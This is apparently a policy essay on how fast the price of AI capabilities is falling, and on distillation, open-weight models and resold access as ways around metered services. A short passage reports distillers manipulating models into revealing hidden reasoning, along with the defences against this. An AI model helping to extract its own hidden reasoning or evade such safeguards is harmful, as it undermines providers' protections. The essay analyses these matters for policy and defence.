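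The most expensive models are often the most capable, so they may also need the most safety work before release. A fair comparison would use models of similar ability but different running costs. If four companies each release three frontier models a year, two years would provide only 24 cases, and few would make good pairs. The embedded assessors could read a company's documents about its decision to hold a model back and record whether it was short of chips, worried about misuse, or wanted to keep its lead.

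Companies will object that such data helps competitors, but dates and test scores reveal much less than training methods do. A company could also publish them three months late, after assessors had checked the originals. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary.

A separate trial could test whether having few operators makes AI more visible. Each company would give a regulator its best internal model's score in a sealed file. One group of forecasters would estimate the score from public information alone, and another would also read the embedded assessors' published reports. If the second group's estimates were much closer, the inspections would be informing the public despite the redactions. If both groups were equally far off, the assessors might still know a lot about the strongest systems, but the public would not.

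## How fast the cost of a given capability is falling

A high price can hold back misuse, or shut out people with little money, only while it lasts. Three studies from 2026 measure how fast the price of AI performance has been falling, and their central estimates run from about 40% a year to more than 90%. The price of a job that costs $50,000 today would fall to $500 in nine years at the slower rate and in less than two at the faster rate. The studies measure different things, so the right figure depends on who is paying and for what.

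### The cheapest way to reach a score

Epoch AI researchers took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For different dates over the past three years, they worked out the lowest price at which anyone could reach a given score (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

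On average, the price of achieving a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Prices fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). Coarser data suggest that prices have fallen at the overall pace since late 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

The price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Right after a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score drops by 66% a quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows steadily in between, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year and about 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up.

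This pattern makes high prices a less reliable protection, because prices fall fastest just after defenders learn what a new model can do. A mass fraud that would cost $1.5 billion in agent time when the capability first appears would cost about $40 million one year later.

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One of their readers pointed out that finishing open-ended work also takes retries, software to check the output and a person to approve it, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. That is probably true for a bank or a hospital, but a fraudster who sends a million messages may not need anyone to approve them. Another reader asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If much of it does, prices could rise again when investors stop covering the losses, but until then attackers benefit from the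 low prices too.

### Algorithms, chips and profit margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

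Performance here is the score on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The quantity of interest is β₂, the rate at which the price changes for models with the same score. The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares only about those two things would never choose it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Annual fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
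|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the software data are consistent with prices not falling. Of the three subjects, repairing software is the closest to what an agent does when it breaks into a network, so the estimate is least certain for the subject most relevant to misuse.

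Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fall faster at higher levels of performance. The price of achieving the best scores on the science exam fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest band of scores fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's figures show a similar pattern, since the highest scores are usually the newest.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. Among these models, the price of a given score on the science and mathematics tests fell a little under 5-fold a year. The researchers assume that cheaper hardware cuts the cost of a given computation by 30% a year. They attribute the rest of the fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. When they included closed models, the price of a given mathematics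 score fell more than twice as fast, and shrinking profit margins may explain some of the difference.

Governments have little control over the part of the fall in cost that comes from better algorithms. A 200% tax on inference would triple its price, but if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would offset the tax after one year.

### A price index for tokens

Statistics offices usually track inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute applied this method to AI and found that prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better model at a similar price, and the usual method doesn't count the improvement.

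Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks and fitted a second kind of index to thousands of listed prices:

log p = α + βθ + δ

Here p is the price per million tokens, θ is the model's capability, β is how much price rises with capability, and δ is the general price level in a given month. The change in δ is the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. Over a year, the average log price rose by 0.07, and β times the gain in capability was 0.58. So δ fell by 0.51 a year, a fall of about 40% in the price of a given capability, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

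The index fell in steps. Half of the fall occurred in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The data end before Anthropic's price cuts in the autumn.

The size of the fall depends heavily on β. In Zhu's main estimate, a model that is one standard deviation more capable costs about 75% more per token. If a company improves its model by that much without changing its price, the improvement counts in the index as a price cut from $1.75 to $1. With a larger β, the same improvement would count as a larger price cut.

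Contamination can distort β, because newer models score above their real ability if benchmark questions have leaked into their training data. Zhu could test nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models from different years. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could other changes between generations. Leaving out those six hardly affected the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate of β from 0.51 to 0.34, and an estimate that ignores measurement error from 0.89 to 0.38. Across all the variants Zhu compared, the price per token fell by 29% to 59% a year.

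Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen, because every interval included zero. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest way to reach some score. Zhu acknowledges that this result is therefore not evidence against the 13-fold figure.

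### Why the estimates differ

| | Roodman and Bye | Gundlach and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | A benchmark score | A benchmark score | Capability estimated from many benchmarks |
| Price measured | Cost of reaching the score | Cost of running the test | Listed price per million tokens |
| Models | The cheapest at each score | Those that no earlier model beats on both price and score | All models with a price and enough scores |
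| Period | Last three years | April 2024 to November 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Annual fall | 13-fold | 5- to 10-fold | 1.7-fold |

The choice of models explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a capability threshold, which is closer to Epoch AI's method. That price fell by 37% a year at one threshold and 57% a year at a higher one, both far less than a 13-fold drop.

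The number of tokens probably explains more. Epoch AI searched across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so its figure includes savings from a new model that answers at once where an older one had to reason at length. An index of prices per token includes none of these savings. In other periods, counting tokens makes the fall look slower. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token for a given performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues got much lower figures, partly because they counted the long reasoning that newer models needed to reach their scores. They also left out the first months of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

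Contamination could exaggerate the fall in all three studies. A cheap model trained on similar questions can match an older model's score without matching its general ability. Zhu's test shows that correcting for this can halve the estimated fall in an index of prices per token, but it doesn't show how much contamination affects the lowest price of reaching a given score.

For misuse, the lowest price for a given capability is the better measure, because an attacker has no reason to buy an average model when a cheaper one will do. A fall of 5- to 13-fold a year is a fair estimate for exam questions and other short problems, and close to the range Denain suggested in his Epoch AI reply to Ord. The rate could be much slower for long agent tasks, for which the only direct estimate in these studies comes from 13 data points on software repair. Zhu's index is more useful for predicting what an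 ordinary business will pay per token, or how much a tax on tokens would raise.

### What the best performance costs

The cost of reaching a given score is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on the same three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Although the price per token generally fell, each new record required a larger model or longer reasoning. On the science exam, about half the progress among the best-value models was associated with higher spending. The link was much weaker in mathematics and software.

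These growth rates are rough because only five to seven models set a record on each test. But they are consistent with the increase in autumn 2026, when the cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests more than doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

A higher cost per task may still be a bargain if the model does work that would take a person much longer. Ord examined this in his essay on the cost of AI agents, using data from METR, which gives agents tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the AI's cost by these human hours, so his hourly costs are not comparable with the $36 for an hour of Fable 5.2's running time.

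Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget for each task. Up to a point, the time horizon grows proportionally faster than the budget, and then the curve flattens. At the best-value point, the cost ranged from 40 cents per human hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. The cost was much higher near the limit of what each model could do, at about $120 an hour for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and $350 an hour for o3 on 1.5-hour tasks.

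Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per human hour. Ord argued that if this continues, METR's trend will show what AI can do long before anyone can afford to use it that way. He cautioned that he had data on only a few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of the expensive o1.

### Three per cent of a human wage

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, posted on the forum LessWrong, reached the opposite conclusion. It compares the cost of runs in which a model succeeded at a task close to its time horizon with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For current frontier models, the model's cost is typically about 3% of the person's, and this ratio has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks.

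The two analyses measure cost differently. Ord used the maximum budget per task that a model needs to reach a certain time horizon. But METR calculates the horizon from tasks of many lengths, and some of the successes that raise it are on tasks far longer than the horizon, so the budget has to be large enough for those. In GPT-5's case, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The model's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, while a horizon in that range requires a budget of more than $10 per task. According to the reanalysis, Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a trend where none exists.

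The reanalysis has the better method for pricing ordinary work because it counts what successful runs cost, not what a tester was willing to spend. Its main weakness is that it leaves out failures. A model may succeed mostly on cheap tasks, and failed attempts also cost money. Including failures raised the typical cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models.

A rough calculation suggests that failures don't change the conclusion. If GPT-5 completes half of its 90-minute tasks at $1.29 each, and each failure costs $10, then each success costs $11.29 in total. An engineer at $120 an hour would cost $180, so the AI still costs only about 6% as much. This leaves out the cost of checking whether the AI succeeded, which could easily exceed the cost of the AI itself, since half an hour of the same engineer's time costs $60.

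Some of the other data are also weak. METR didn't record exact costs for most runs, so the reanalysis assumes that models read about as many tokens as they write. Agents usually read far more, but the assumption agreed reasonably well with the few exact costs METR had. Critics of METR's work also say that the human times for many of the longest tasks are only estimates, which affects both sides of this dispute.

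Ord's figures still matter to anyone who wants a model's best performance. Budgets above $10 per task raised GPT-5's horizon from about two hours to three and a half, mostly because the model succeeded, at high cost, on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. A government laboratory or a well-funded attacker might pay for that, but most users would choose a shorter task or wait for the next model.

Bills can also rise while the AI's cost stays at 3% of the human wage. In the same data, time horizons double about every three months, even when the AI's cost is capped at 1/32 of the human wage. The longest tasks a model can do therefore become roughly 12 to 16 times longer each year, and their cost rises in proportion. But the AI remains much cheaper than a person. If the ratio held for a task that takes an engineer a month, worth about $19,000 in wages, the AI would do it for less than $600. This is evidence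 against the hope that people will at first be cheaper than machines, at least for software work. It suggests that agents are usually limited by their ability rather than by the user's budget.

### Chip prices and rents

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in the price of a given capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

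If chips had stopped improving and everything else had continued as before, the price of a given capability would have fallen about 9-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and a hundredfold fall would have taken 2.1 years instead of 1.8. The delay would be longer than this because worse chips would also slow research on algorithms. Even so, a policy that affects only chip prices has a limited effect on the price of a capability.

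For most of 2026, renting chips became more expensive while tokens became cheaper (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives figures from two firms that track rents. In early December, Ornn put the rent of an Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis showed a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62.

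Providers can cut token prices while chip rents rise if they accept lower margins or get more work out of each chip. They seem to have at least got more work out of each chip, since capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Signs of a surplus appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). A Chinese news report, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), says that SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12.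 Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX is now offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. By late November, Ornn's index for the B200 was 9% below its peak earlier that month, and its index for the H200 was 16% below.

It is too early to call this a lasting fall. Silicon Data, another firm that tracks rents, told reporters it had seen no evidence of an effect on demand. Ornn recorded a small dip in the on-demand market when the new American rule on remote access took effect, but called it a one-off. Rents in early December were still well above their early September level.

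Even large changes in rent matter little next to the other trends. When the price of a capability falls 13-fold a year, a 40% rise in rents delays the fall by about seven weeks. Higher rents affect a thief who runs a stolen model more directly, because the thief pays them. At the H200's late-November rate of $6.53 an hour, 25 chips cost about $3,900 a day, more than three times the $1,200 calculated earlier from 2025 rents. A criminal gang could still afford that for a week or two.

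### How long a high price lasts

Suppose that a job costs C₀ when AI can first do it, and that its price falls by a factor of r each year. After T years it costs C₀ divided by r to the power T. Setting this equal to C₁, the most that a particular user can pay, gives the delay before that user can afford it:

T = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

The table applies the formula to a job that initially costs $50,000. In the slowing-rate row, the annual fall in cost starts at 75-fold, slows steadily to 4.7-fold over two years, and then stays there.

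| Rate of fall | Years until $5,000 | Years until $500 | Years until $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 5-fold a year | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Zhu's index (40% a year) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The nine years in the last row would be a poor guide to when an attacker can afford the job, because Zhu's index tracks listed prices per token across the whole market, while the attacker can switch to the cheapest model that works or to one that needs fewer tokens. A government that counted on nine years could lose its protection after two. If it prepared for two years and the price took nine to fall, it would have spent the money early, which is a much less serious mistake.

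The delay depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so it is the same for a fraud whose cost has to fall from $1.5 billion to $15 million as for a job whose cost has to fall from $50,000 to $500. The formula assumes that the model is on sale, so it leaves out any delay from restricted access, as with Mythos.

New capabilities may start at increasingly high prices. If the cost of the best performance rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a capability that arrives a year later starts at 3 to 18 times the price. With prices falling 13-fold a year, it would take between 0.4 and 1.1 years longer to become equally cheap. At the top of that range, each new capability would take longer to reach ordinary users than the last, and high prices would provide protection for longer. Records on three benchmarks are thin evidence for such a forecast, and starting prices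 can rise 18-fold a year only while someone is willing to pay them.

### Data that would settle the disagreement

Zhu asks for monthly token counts per task, and Gundlach and colleagues want everyone who tests models to publish what the tests cost. One testing organisation could supply both. It would need a few hundred private agent tasks, including software repair and attacks on practice networks, and would have to measure how long skilled people take on each. Every month it would run the best available model, along with any model that might solve a fixed share of the tasks at the lowest cost. It would publish the tokens read, cached and written, the price paid, and the cost of failed attempts.

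Keeping the tasks private would limit contamination, and replacing some of them every few months would help reveal it. If a model did much better on the old tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old ones had probably leaked. Providers would also have to report the average price customers pay after discounts, because all three studies rely mainly on listed prices.

The competing rates would soon give very different results for a set of tasks that costs $100 at the start:

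| Rate of fall | Cost after six months | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $28 | $8 |
| 5-fold a year | $45 | $20 |
| 40% a year | $77 | $60 |

The same records could resolve the dispute between Ord and the reanalysis. The testers would run every model with the same agent software and divide the full cost of each success, including failed attempts and checking, by the human wage for the task. If that ratio rose over a year as models took on longer tasks, Ord would be right that affordable AI is falling behind the headline trend. If it stayed near a few per cent, price would do little to limit the use of agents for tasks they can already do.

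## Whether distillation and open models take capability out of metered services

As a capability gets cheaper, it becomes easier to run outside the company that developed it, where that company can't meter its use. Distillation, which trains a cheaper model to imitate a more capable one, makes similar models quicker to build. In 2026, US companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission.

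### From long reasoning to a cheaper model

The developer first collects problems, preferably ones with answers that software can check. The expensive model, known as the teacher, reasons through each problem at length and often makes several attempts. The developer discards the failed attempts and trains the cheaper model, the student, to predict the successful ones token by token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

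L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the probability the student assigned to that token, given the problem and the text so far. L is large when the student assigned low probabilities to the teacher's tokens. After enough examples, the student writes similar reasoning on new problems. If the developer keeps only the shortest successful attempts, the student also learns to finish in fewer tokens.

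Outsiders usually get only the text the teacher model produces, but a company that owns the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every token in the vocabulary. Those probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone.

Suppose the teacher uses 10,000 tokens per problem at $50 per million, or 50 cents. A million worked solutions then cost $500,000. If the student solves similar problems with 4,000 tokens at $1 per million, each one costs 0.4 cents. Excluding training costs, the developer recovers the price of the examples after about a million problems. A company that copies a model still needs chips for training. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, explains that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get from the teacher and partly on the compute available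 for training.

### AlphaGo Zero

Distillation on its own makes a capability cheaper. A developer can also repeat it in a cycle that raises capability, as DeepMind did in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Ord uses AlphaGo Zero to explain what might happen with language models.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters were random at first. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other with the help of a search program, which followed promising lines of play and called the network thousands of times. This step is called amplification, because the network plays better with the search than without it. In the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected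 and the results of the games directly from the position. The improved network then guided the search in the next round.

After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was beating that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. By then its estimated Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, still professional level.

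Elo ratings translate into expected results. A player rated D points below an opponent should win this share of games:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The network alone is rated 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search, so it should win about one game in 210,000 against that version and about one in 50 against AlphaGo Lee. The Elo formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but they show that most of the superhuman strength still depended on inference during the game. Distillation had made professional play thousands of times cheaper per move. Someone who copied the network could also add the search back for a few important games, much as an attacker with a stolen or downloaded model can pay for extra inference on a few tasks.

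### Which parts carry over to language models

One round of amplification and distillation already works for language models. Long reasoning improves a model's answers, and training a cheaper model on those answers gives it some of the gain. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1.

It is less clear whether developers can repeat the cycle hundreds of times. In Go, the rules determine who won, and the program can generate as many new games as it needs. Language models' outputs can be checked as reliably only in fields such as mathematics and programming. For other fields, Ord suggests that a developer could generate many essays, edit them intensively and keep the best, but a model would probably have to judge them, and each round could compound that model's mistakes.

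The process could also level off early, need a larger model in every round, take too long, or require years of engineering. In October 2025, Ord wrote that he had seen no laboratory use it successfully for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt. Developers disclose little about their training, so outsiders can't tell whether this has changed. Ord adds that the process might work in some fields but not others, producing models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming but not in general.

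Who runs the cycle matters for metering. A company can move the frontier forward by amplifying its own model. If it only copies another company's outputs, it will usually end up behind the model it copied and need a lot of its own inference to go further. Copying can therefore shorten the time a capability stays exclusive without putting the copier in the lead.

### Other savings, and who benefits from them

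Distillation is one of several ways to make inference cheaper. Epoch AI lists others that reduce the cost of each token, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes three more from the Chinese company DeepSeek: its version of the mixture-of-experts design, a compressed form of attention, and a method for predicting several tokens at once. Some of these savings are available only to an operator handling many simultaneous requests, while others help a person with one machine.

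| Technique | How it saves | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | The model reaches its answer in fewer tokens | Everyone |
| Large batches | One reading of the parameters serves many requests | Large operators |
| Paged attention | Software divides stored context into small blocks, so more conversations fit in memory | Large operators |
| Mixture of experts | Each token uses only a small share of the parameters | Mostly large operators, since memory must hold all the parameters |
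| Sparse attention | Each token draws on only a selection of earlier tokens | Anyone with long texts |
| Compressed context | The chip stores less data for each earlier token | Everyone |
| Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction | A cheap guess at several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass | Mostly single users |
| Offloading | Ordinary memory holds data that doesn't fit on the chip | Mostly single users, who accept slower output |
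| Quantization | The chip stores each parameter in fewer bits | Everyone, especially people with little memory |

Speculative decoding helps single users because their chips are mostly idle. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, a lone user's chip took 5 milliseconds per token, nearly all of it to read parameters. If a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts three of them on average, the same 5 milliseconds produce three tokens instead of one. An operator with a full batch has no idle processor for checking the guesses.

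Memory savings determine which models fit on one machine. Storing each parameter in half a byte and compressing the context tenfold reduces the memory the same model needs with a 50,000-token context from 60 gigabytes to 9, which fits on a good gaming card. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### How far open models lag

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

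How far open models lag depends on what the test measures and when the latest open model came out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

| Measure | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average gap | September 2026 | About 4 months |
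| Length of tasks that models can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Average over 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open model that fits on a consumer graphics card | December 2025 | A year or less |

The second and third figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted trends to METR's data and found that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed-model rate, a lead of 4.4 months means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

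An earlier forecast of this kind has just failed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend in Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't trust the forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap had reopened in 2025.

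Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap between open and closed models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once the best closed models score close to 100%, further improvement can't extend their lead on that test, so the gap seems to close.

Hacking is the most relevant of these measures for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to approved organisations in June, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in December or January, at the early end of the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected.

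These comparisons exclude models that companies have not released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open models may therefore be further behind the best unreleased models than behind the best models on the market.

The best open models are also too large for a home computer. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Holding all the parameters in memory at two bytes each takes 25 H100s. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which would still require 21 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. But they then fit on one server with eight H100s, which a small company or a criminal gang can rent.

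People who can't or don't want to run an open model themselves can pay a hosting company to do it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Hosts have to count tokens to bill their customers, so much open-model use is still metered, though not by the models' developers.

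### The accusations of 2026

Complaints about unauthorized distillation go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to the legal website Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)).

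Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, contains much larger numbers.

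| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The US government made similar accusations the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, and says the Chinese government is probably aware of this. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities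 over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

These accusations come from the Chinese companies' competitors and from the US government, which sees China as a rival. Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls, and most of its evidence, such as account metadata and shared infrastructure, is private. The government's advisory contains at least one error or unclear claim. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 up to mid-2025, but neither was released until later that year. Still, two companies and three agencies describe the same practice, and their counts are specific. The counts don't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from the copied text. American companies also publish capable weights, so open models would keep spreading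 even if all unauthorized distillation stopped.

The campaigns also show that a usage limit on each account would have to restrict ordinary customers to catch distillers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. The typical agent described earlier takes 180 steps an hour and would reach that number in under five hours. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. This supports the case for combining counts across accounts and providers, which the US agencies also recommend.

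### Hiding the reasoning

Many AI companies now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original, to make the text they sell less useful for training. In a test by Anthropic, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8% (许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report). Summaries clearly reduce what a student model learns, but one that scores 71.8% is still useful.

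Distillers have tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such attempt, which began in early July 2026 and manipulated the model rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since made such attempts harder, with their success rate in its own tests falling from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

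Even a 99% cut in the number of exchanges may leave many. In Alibaba's campaign, it would leave about 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic's research found that distillation can produce large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Another defence alters the model's output. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change the probabilities from which a model picks its tokens so that its reasoning is much less useful as training data. The US agencies similarly advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. But if the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets a worse answer without knowing it.

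These protections have other drawbacks. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning and need to see it to notice an agent going wrong before it does something destructive. Hiding the reasoning to keep a capability inside a metered service can therefore weaken customers' oversight of the agent.

One company's defences may also send distillers to a competitor. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, where Zhipu's employees said they expected weaker safeguards. Distillers can also buy saved conversations from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, so the provider has no distiller's account to ban.

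### Resold and stolen access

Criminals can use a closed model without copying it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so resellers known as transfer stations use false identities and stolen cards to open accounts, then pass their customers' requests to the model. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. So for now, cheap access mainly makes known attacks faster and more frequent. Anthropic's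 September report is consistent with this, since the hackers the company caught had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

Nobody can inspect or block requests when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private chips. Resold access hides who the customer is, but the provider can still do both. For example, a Chinese studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic found the operation, banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies.

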